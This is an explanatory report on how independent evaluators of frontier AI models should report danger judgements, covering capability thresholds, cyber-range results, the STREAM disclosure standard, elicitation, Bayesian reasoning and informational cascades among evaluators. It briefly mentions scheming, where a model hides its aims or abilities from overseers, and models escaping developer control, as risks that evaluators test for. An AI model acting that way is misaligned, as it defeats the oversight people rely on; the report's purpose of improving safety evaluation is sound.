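# How independent evaluators should report their judgements of AI danger

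## Evaluators, judgements and the choices in a reporting format

An independent evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model, or a review of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation outside the company that built it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and a few dangers that could cause large-scale harm: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developers' control. Developers test for the same dangers themselves, but increasingly they, governments and the public have several outside reports on the same model and must form one view of the risk from them. How well they do this depends partly on the reporting format, the rules for what each evaluator states, when, and to whom.

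### Who evaluates

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. No law requires developers to use independent evaluators, who often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free model access. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it, and the security firm Irregular tests models with hacking challenges.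 OpenAI has used the work of all four, and described its work with outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Large consultancies have also started to do assessments. Accenture, for example, began an embedded assessment at Anthropic in September 2026.

Governments also run evaluators. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop noted in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft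 and xAI before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, based on figures in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

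These organisations do different kinds of work for developers, all called "evaluation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, sorts the work by purpose. An outside assessor may check the developer's own tests and reasoning, use different methods to see whether the conclusion holds, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Readers should want to know which of these happened, because the same statement of agreement can rest on different evidence. An assessor who read the developer's safety argument and found it sound has learned about the argument, but has not gathered the new evidence about the model that further tests would provide.

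### Thresholds, scores and judgements

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm. A capability threshold is a stated level of that ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework has two such levels for hacking, High and Critical. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

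OpenAI published that wording in August 2026 because it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. That is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached Critical capability, but OpenAI still tightened security, monitored every agentic use of the model, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Four months later, on 1 December, an outside evaluator, AISI, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) how OpenAI's models had done on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practice attacks. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research domain in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every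 time. AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This last statement is a judgement, meaning a conclusion about danger that goes beyond the test scores that help to justify it.

The threshold's own words show what lies between the two. The evidence that the simulated network was a "hardened target" is mixed. It had no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its security design. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many departures from a well-defended company: nobody was watching the network and responding, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the software patches dated from before September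 2026. The case that the attacks were "novel" looks strong. The agents received only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. It is harder to call the attacks "end-to-end", because a router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They skipped that stage and began from what the institute called "a position of assumed compromise", in a passage that Mathur quoted in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

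AISI knew all this and still chose Critical. One of its other grounds was its belief that the models' real capabilities likely exceed what it showed, which Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The judgement seems defensible, but another competent reader of the same runs could have chosen a lower rating.

The NCSC was more cautious. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. According to Help Net Security, he also said it was "perhaps likely" that, given the usual state of security at British firms, the latest models could compromise some of them with no human attacker involved. His statements don't contradict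 AISI's, because he was answering a defender's question about real organisations, while AISI was commenting on a developer's threshold. Averaging "supports Critical" and "not proof" would therefore combine answers to different questions.

Scores from other evaluators leave the same gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Nobody can tell whether 38% is above or below the Critical threshold until someone argues for what share a Critical model should solve.

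### Four choices in every format

Every reporting format settles four matters, whether or not anyone sat down to design it.

An evaluator can report a score, a verdict on whether the threshold has been met, a probability, or some mixture of these, with more or less detail about the test conditions. AISI's word "support" tells readers that the institute favours the Critical rating, but not whether it thinks the rating is 60% or 99% likely to be right. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a common standard, AEF-1, for disclosing test conditions and conflicts of interest, but according to NPR the field has no settled rules about what goes into a report.

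Evaluators may or may not know what others have concluded when they give their own view. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI, which is the model's developer and not a fellow evaluator, launched it later that month with a Critical rating, and AISI published its supporting view after that. The order of publication alone cannot show whether OpenAI's rating influenced AISI, which may have reached its view from its own result of 12 successes out of 12.

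Someone also decides who receives the report. AISI published its December results on its website. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An evaluator can also give its findings only to the developer.

Last, someone may have the power to block the report or cut parts of it. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to submit publications to the company for written approval. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

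These choices are separate, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Five evaluators could keep their conclusions from one another until all had committed, then publish them in full. They could also talk freely throughout and send one joint report to a minister who keeps it confidential.

### "Sealed" and "affiliated"

"Sealed" and "open" can describe either whether evaluators see each other's judgements or whether the public sees them. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders submit prices without seeing the others, though the auctioneer may then read them all aloud. When a court seals a record, it hides the record from the public, though both parties know what is in it. A demand for "sealed" evaluations could therefore be a demand for independence or for secrecy, and arguments for one don't support the other. From here on, a *sealed* judgement is one that an evaluator commits to before seeing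 what other evaluators concluded, even if it is later made public. An *open* judgement is one that other evaluators can see before they give their own. A *confidential* report goes to the developer, a government or another chosen recipient, but not to the public.

"Affiliated" is a worse term, because both of its meanings concern how evaluators relate to each other. In everyday use it describes organisations with a connection. METR, for instance, lists AISI among its funders and partners, so two of the best-known evaluators are financially linked. In this report, an *institutional tie* is a link through money, staff, access or commercial business between an evaluator and a developer, a funder or another evaluator. In statistics and auction theory, *affiliated signals* are pieces of private evidence related so that a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely. Evaluators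 with no institutional tie can still have affiliated signals, and normally do.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A probability of 75% is the same thing as odds of 3 to 1: three chances that the claim is true for each chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds are convenient because evidence acts on them by simple multiplication. The multiplier is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is not:

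likelihood ratio = P(evidence | dangerous) ÷ P(evidence | not dangerous)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 50 of 100 models have crossed some threshold, and a test raises an alarm for 35 of those 50 and for 15 of the other 50. An alarm is then 70% likely for a model past the threshold and 30% likely for one short of it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. An alarm changes the odds that a model has crossed the threshold from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70%. Counting gives the same answer, since 35 of the 50 alarms are correct. Without an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 3/7 and the probability falls to 30%.

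If only 10 of the 100 models are past the threshold, the same test raises an alarm for 7 of them and for 27 of the other 90. An alarm now means a probability of 7 in 34, about 21%, that a model is past the threshold. Two evaluators with identical evidence could therefore report 70% and 21% only because they started with different probabilities. A bare probability mixes the evidence with the starting point, and reporting the likelihood ratio keeps the two separate.

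Under the same rule, a dispute over the AISI range would be about how often a model short of the Critical threshold would sweep it, since a model past the threshold very probably would. If a model short of the threshold would do so one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is close to 10. If the router fault made the range so much easier that it would do so one time in two, the ratio is only about 2. Running the test 12 times does little to settle this, because the same fault was there in every run. The later runs are mostly evidence that the models are reliable on this particular network.

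That is an example of a general condition on Bayes' rule. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to take the first piece as already known. Multiplying separately calculated ratios is safe when the pieces are *conditionally independent*, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the other either among models past the threshold or among models short of it.

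### Five evaluators and one model

We can compare reporting formats using one hypothetical case. Five evaluators judge whether the same model has crossed a defined threshold. They agree on what the threshold means, and all start from a probability of 50% that the model has crossed it. Each then collects private evidence, such as its own test results, that would by itself move this probability to 70% or 30%.

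Those two numbers determine how good the evidence is. Each evaluator's likelihood ratio is 7/3 or 3/7, which is possible only if alarming evidence turns up 70% of the time when the model has crossed the threshold and 30% of the time when it has not. An evaluator working alone is therefore right 70% of the time. A decision-maker, such as a regulator, has to combine the five reports into one probability. Besides the five numbers, the regulator needs to know whether the evaluators had seen each other's conclusions and whether their errors were likely to be correlated.

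Suppose two of the five evaluators have conditionally independent evidence, so that neither copies the other and they share no blind spot. Before any testing, each has a 50% chance of finding alarming evidence. If the first finds some, the model has probably crossed the threshold, and the chance that the second also finds some rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Their signals are therefore affiliated. When each signal is either high or low, affiliation requires that the chance of two highs times the chance of two lows be at least as large as the product of the chances of the two mixed results. Here the first product is 0.29 × 0.29 and the second is 0.21 × 0.21, so the condition holds.

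Competent people examining the same model should therefore agree some of the time. A *shared error* is a mistake that several evaluators make because they rely on the same access, methods, information or incentives. Shared errors raise agreement above that 58%, and a reader who sees only two matching reports cannot tell how much of the match comes from the model and how much from the evaluators.

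## What a report must state for others to use it

The shortest report an evaluator can give is a verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold. A score or a probability needs more explanation. A likelihood ratio, given with the evaluator's starting probability, lets readers recalculate the final probability, and a full argument with its evidence lets them check the reasoning. Evaluators with two weeks' notice will be tempted to give only a verdict, score or probability, which doesn't let readers do either.

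### What a verdict throws away

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a new model has crossed some threshold at 10%. Two evaluators start from the same figure, gather conditionally independent evidence, and each end up at 40%. Both use the word "dangerous" only above 50%, so both report "not dangerous". The regulator would probably relax after reading the two reports, even though the combined evidence puts the probability at 80%.

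In odds, 10% is 1:9 and 40% is 2:3, so moving from 10% to 40% takes a likelihood ratio of 6. The second evaluator's evidence multiplies the odds by 6 again, which gives 36:9, or 4:1.

Counting models gives the same result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are past the threshold, and a warning sign turns up in 60% of those 100 and in 10% of the other 900. One evaluator finds the sign in 60 models past the threshold and 90 short of it, so 40% of the models with the sign are past the threshold. Two independent evaluators both find it in 36 models past the threshold and 9 short of it, so 80% of the models where both find the sign are past the threshold.

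An evaluator who doesn't find the sign ends up at about 5%, and also reports "not dangerous". The same pair of verdicts therefore covers very different situations:

| Evaluators who found the warning sign | Their verdicts | Probability on all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Not dangerous, not dangerous | 80% |
| One | Not dangerous, not dangerous | 23% |
| Neither | Not dangerous, not dangerous | 2% |

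A regulator who knew about the 50% rule would learn nothing from these verdicts, and should stay at 10%. Lowering the cutoff to 20% would fix this case, because the regulator could then tell from the verdict whether the evaluator had found the sign. But real tests have many more than two possible results, and any single cutoff lumps most of them together.

Setting the cutoff also means weighing missed dangers against needless restrictions, which is arguably the regulator's decision. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice whenever 9 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. This regulator would want to restrict a model at 40%, and an evaluator who calls that model "not dangerous" has weighed the two errors differently without saying so.

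Reports still need verdicts, because safety frameworks need something to trigger the stronger safeguards. Allowing a third verdict, "cannot rule out", helps a little. OpenAI used it in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If two evaluators who each put the probability at 40% had both written "cannot rule out", they would at least not have given false comfort. But the phrase fits a probability of 15% as well as one of 85%.

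### Scores and their margins

A score avoids the need for a cutoff, but other people can't use it unless the report describes it in detail. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department ISED, proposes that every evaluator state at least the purpose of the measurement and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpreting the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest.

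The institute illustrates the uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions. By the same standard formula, a second model with 87 correct answers has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The difference between the two scores could easily be due to luck in the choice of questions.

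The interval covers only that kind of luck. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's cyber range, the formula gives a success rate between 76% and 100%, and the router fault doesn't widen that interval. Readers can learn of such a fault only from a caveat in words, which is also on the Canadian list.

American guidance covers many of the same points. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The practices deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying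 a result beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, and it treats releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

Those last details come from Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which mainly objects that average accuracy hides too much. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times, and found that agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. An agent with a 70% success rate may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. The researchers prefer the first kind because its owner can work around known weaknesses.

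An attacker can usually try again after a failure. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its failures are random, a second attempt raises the success rate to 91%. If it always fails on the same 30% of tasks, the rate stays at 70% no matter how many times the attacker retries. Two agents with the same score can therefore pose quite different threats, and a reader can tell them apart only if the report gives results by task and by run.

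A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. In *New Report*, NIST warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions, get the uncertainty wrong, or mix up different meanings of "performance", such as accuracy on the questions asked and accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. In tests with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, NIST found that a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty could measure the wider accuracy correctly and use the data more efficiently than simpler methods.

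All this guidance is about measurement, with little on how to turn measurements into a judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators but put the interpretation of results outside the document's scope. An evaluator could follow all of it without saying whether the scores are alarming.

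### Words for probability

Evaluators who do interpret their results often use words such as "unlikely" or "low risk". Intelligence agencies have long had trouble with such words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but a senior reader at the State Department thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

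The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33% and "very likely" as one above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how members of the public read these terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word, people's interpretations were closer to the official meanings and agreed more across languages. In an earlier American experiment, Budescu and two colleagues had found that readers strayed from the official meanings even when they had the definitions available. So an evaluation report should put the number in the sentence, because a glossary at the back probably won't be enough.

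These were lay readers, and a regulator's staff may do better. The example of Kent's colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because they were professionals who had drafted the sentence together.

"Low risk" is more ambiguous than "unlikely", because risk combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. One evaluator may use the phrase for a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and another for a probable but minor harm. A regulator who read both reports would wrongly conclude that the evaluators agreed.

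### A probability and where it started

A number removes that ambiguity, and adding the starting probability takes only a few more words. An evaluator who writes "we started at 10% and are now at 40%" has given readers enough to work out the likelihood ratio, which is 6. A regulator who would have started at 30% can multiply odds of 3:7 by 6 to get 18:7, or 72%.

Deciding where the 6 should come from is harder. Ideally, evaluators would run the test on many models already known to be past the threshold or short of it. Hardly any such models exist for the most severe thresholds, so the ratio has to depend partly on expert judgement. Evaluators can still break that judgement into two questions: how often would a model past the threshold produce this result, and how often would a model just short of it? The second question tends to be neglected, although the weight of the AISI result depends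 on it. If two experts answer it differently, they can at least identify the source of their disagreement.

A regulator can't tell from two ratios, even well-founded ones, how much the evidence behind them overlaps. If both evaluators had used the same question bank with the same flaw, the second 6 would add very little evidence, and the regulator should stay near 40%. The formulas given later for partial overlap all require the amount of overlap as an input, so readers need to see how each evaluator reached its figure.

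### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a report should state about one kind of evidence, benchmarks of what a model can do in chemistry and biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their organisations included METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, and they took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

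| Group | Criteria | What a reader should find |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test is about, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the methods used to draw out its best performance |
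| Model performance | 3 | Suitable averages or maximums, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its basis, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, time available for review, disagreements |

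Graders give a report 1 point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Half a point requires everything in a stated minimum, and a full point requires the minimum plus all or most of a longer list. The minimum for sample size, for example, is the number of questions the model faced. If the evaluator used only part of a longer test, a full point also requires the length of the original and how the evaluator picked the subset. Graders score the first five groups of criteria separately for each test, but can score the interpretation group once for the whole report.

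McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short of full marks on any of STREAM's 28 criteria. But a perfect score would not mean that the model is safe, or even that the tests were good, because STREAM grades disclosure. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws. Evaluators may leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

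The criterion on disagreements deserves more attention than its place near the bottom of the list suggests. In the sample text, three of a safety team's eight members disagree with the rating, each for a stated reason. Those reasons are much more useful than a consensus to someone combining several reports, because another evaluator's results may bear directly on one of them.

### How real reports measured up

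Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped to write the standard, then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They graded the reports that came with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most. For most tests, two of them graded independently, and all three then settled the differences by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Only one person did the first grading of the Gemini report. The companies could object before the grades became final.

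At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single test, because human and automated grading have separate criteria, as do tests with and without a human baseline. At least one report earned partial or full credit on some test for 16 of those 23 criteria, and at least one report earned full credit for 8 of them. Each individual test did much worse than these combined results. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

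No report met the remaining seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three of them: printing a sample question from the tests, describing elicitation in enough detail, and giving concrete conditions under which the report's conclusion about the model's abilities would have been wrong. An outsider most needs the last two to estimate a likelihood ratio.

Some of the smaller omissions also changed what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which made its results look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found the model ahead of them on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version.

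A report must state which version of a test it used, because readers need this to interpret the scores. OpenAI's report had o3 tied with the older o1 at 59% on a virology test, in a version where the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, where they must identify every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably hit a ceiling, which hid a real improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after OpenAI's report.

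Three reports from a few months of 2025 are a small and now old sample, and the graders had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. All three also came from developers, and outside evaluators may well do better, particularly at describing methods, which is their specialty. But outside evaluators can also be at a disadvantage, because they may not know which safeguards the developer left on or how the version they tested differs from the one on sale.

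### What would have changed the conclusion

To meet STREAM's falsification criterion, a report has to state what results would have led to a different rating. McCaslin and colleagues defend this by appeal to scientific method, but Bayes' rule gives a more direct reason. If an evaluator would have written "below the threshold" whatever the tests had shown, that conclusion was equally probable for a dangerous model and a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. A reader who doesn't know what would have changed the evaluator's mind can't rule this out.

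The worry is plausible. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the reports of the same three companies. OpenAI had said that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI described as close to saturated. The report did not explain what results would have shown that the model could give novices this help. OpenAI may have had a good answer, but outsiders had no way to find out.

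Writing the conditions down before testing is better still, because it stops evaluators from changing them after seeing the results. Stein-Perlman gives an example in which the conditions seem to have changed. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that it no longer considered one set of biology tests valid for ruling out danger. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic used the tests again, stated that the models were below the threshold, and did not mention its earlier remark.

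McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample answer in which the developer sends in advance, to the British and American institutes, its conditions for raising the risk rating. The rating goes up if at least three of five conditions are met, including scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks and a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices who use the model. These conditions let readers see how close the model came to a higher rating. The rating alone doesn't show this, because it is the same whether the model meets two conditions or none.

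Evaluators can reasonably object that they judge the evidence as a whole and can't reduce that judgement to a checklist. Reed and colleagues accept much of this. They ask evaluators only to give, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and evaluators may later depart from it if they explain why. This request seems reasonable, because evaluators who can't describe even one alarming set of results probably don't yet know what their tests are for.

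### How hard the evaluator tried

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester set it up badly. *Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do, for example by improving its instructions or giving it tools, more time or more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test assumes that elicitation was adequate, that the evaluator has thought of all the relevant threats, and that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones. They want regulators to make developers state and justify each assumption, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Stating and justifying each assumption would improve an evaluator's report, whether or not regulators should halt development.

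Better elicitation and more attempts can raise a model's score substantially. Stein-Perlman reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated its model's score on a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman says these cases are hand-picked, but large gains from extra attempts are unsurprising. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

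Poor elicitation weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. The test in the five-evaluator case raises an alarm for 70 of every 100 models past the threshold and for 30 of every 100 short of it. If clumsy prompting suppresses half of the alarms in both groups, those numbers fall to 35 and 15. An alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it still raises a starting probability of 50% to 70%. But the absence of an alarm now lowers that probability only to 43%, rather than 30%, because the test raises no alarm for 65 of every 100 models past the threshold and 85 of every 100 short of it. Details of elicitation therefore matter most in reassuring reports, where readers are least likely to look for them.

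STREAM asks evaluators to report the prompts or how they designed them, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and any attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Its sample text even gives the numbers of staff and hours. The International Network adds that evaluators should record the settings they tried and discarded, so others can judge whether the final test was fair.

It also warns of the opposite error, in which an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts, reports the score on the same questions, and so overstates what the model can do on new ones. The network's remedy is to divide the questions into separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. The evaluator leaves this last set untouched until tuning is over.

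### The charge of false precision

Many evaluators would object to putting a number on their judgement at all. Nobody has a record of past models whose danger is known from which to calculate a figure like 40%, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have not yet built up a track record of forecasts about future models either. A minister may still read "40%" as a measurement, when "we are seriously concerned but unsure" would have been more honest.

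This has some merit, but each reader of the verbal version still has to supply a number, and readers supply very different ones. Anyone who then decides whether to restrict the model acts as if the probability were above or below some level, even if they never write that level down.

Evidence also suggests that the finer distinctions in people's estimates carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics into the broad bands that common verbal expressions stand for. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Those forecasters soon found out whether they were right and could learn from their scores. Judgements about capability thresholds may go unresolved for years, or forever, so evaluators' numbers are probably rougher. Still, evaluators who never state numbers can't build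 the track record they are said to lack.

When an estimate is rough, it is better to report a range. Suppose each of the two evaluators at the start of this section had written, instead of 6, that its evidence was between 3 and 10 times as probable if the model was dangerous as if it was not. From a starting point of 10%, each report alone would give a probability of danger between 25% and 53%. If their evidence is independent, the two reports together give between 50% and 92%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is five times the probability the regulator began with.

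## How seeing earlier judgements changes later ones

An evaluator who has read another evaluator's conclusion will often take it into account, and usually should, because a competent colleague's judgement is evidence about the model. But the evaluator's own report then partly repeats that conclusion, and someone who reads both reports may count the same evidence twice.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes *informational cascades*, in which each person does best to follow the people before them, whatever their own information suggests. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached much the same result. Everyone in these models wants to be right and reasons correctly, yet most of their information goes unused.

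In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private hint, equally reliable for all. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint for B cancels out the first person's hint for A, leaving only the slight initial lean towards A, so she goes there too. She would have gone to A whichever hint she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All hundred eat at A, although B is almost certainly better.

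### Five evaluators reporting in turn

Suppose our five evaluators, whose private tests are each right 70% of the time, report publicly one after another. Each reports only yes (the model has crossed the threshold) or no. If the earlier reports and its own test result together make yes and no equally likely, an evaluator reports its own result.

The first evaluator reports what its tests suggest. If it says yes, the AI is dangerous, and the second evaluator also has alarming evidence, the second says yes too. If the second has reassuring evidence, the two findings cancel out, so it goes with its own tests and says no. The second report therefore always reveals the second evaluator's evidence.

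Suppose the first two evaluators both say yes. The third multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice and gets 49:9, or 84%. Reassuring results from its own tests would only lower the odds to 7:3, or 70%, so it says yes whatever its tests show. The fourth evaluator can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third report and is in the same position as the third was. The same is true of the fifth. If the first two evaluators had disagreed, their reports would have cancelled out, and the third would have started from the original odds.

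The first two reports are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and split 42% of the time. After a split, the next two evaluators face the same chances. By the end of the fourth report, a correct cascade has started in 49% + 42% × 49%, or about 70% of cases, and a wrong one in about 13%. In the remaining cases, about 18%, the fifth evaluator relies on its own evidence and is right 70% of the time. The fifth report is thus right about 82% of the time.

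A majority of five sealed reports would be right about 84% of the time, which is only 1.8 percentage points more often than if each evaluator saw the earlier reports. The gap is small because the two methods give different answers only when the first two evaluators agree and the evidence of all three others points the other way. That happens in 4.4% of cases, made up of 3.1% where the sealed majority is right and 1.3% where the first two evaluators are right.

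The gap grows with more evaluators. If 25 report in turn, the last report is right about 84% of the time, while a majority of 25 sealed reports is right about 98% of the time. A cascade has almost certainly started long before the twenty-fifth report, and correct cascades outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 9 regardless of the number of evaluators.

These figures depend on how undecided evaluators break ties. Banerjee also has undecided people follow their own information, and chose his tie rules to minimize herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, which makes the second report less informative. With coin tosses, the fifth report in our example is right only 75% of the time.

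Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a small difference in skill can also make one early evaluator decisive. Suppose the first evaluator's evidence is right 75% of the time. If it reports danger, the odds of danger are 3:1. Reassuring tests by a second evaluator lower them only to 9:7, which still favours danger, so the second evaluator copies the first, and so does everyone after it. The fifth report is now right 75% of the time rather than 82%, although one evaluator has improved and none has got worse. A majority of sealed reports would be right 85% of the time. Letting the best-equipped evaluator publish first could therefore be a mistake.

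Cascades are fragile, though. Even a long one rests on very little evidence, here the first two reports, so a late evaluator with much better tests has no reason to defer to a long run of identical verdicts. If their tests are right 90% of the time, for example, a reassuring result would move them from odds of 49:9 to 49:81, a 38% probability of danger, and they would say no.

Real evaluators also don't report in such a neat order. When several of them test the same model in the two weeks before release, they can't copy each other's verdicts because none has been published yet. Copying seems more likely afterwards, when slower evaluators finish their work, or when everyone already knows how the previous model was rated.

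### How much unanimity is worth

With only five evaluators, open reporting reduces accuracy by about two percentage points, which a regulator might accept. The larger harm is that when evaluators copy earlier judgements, their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

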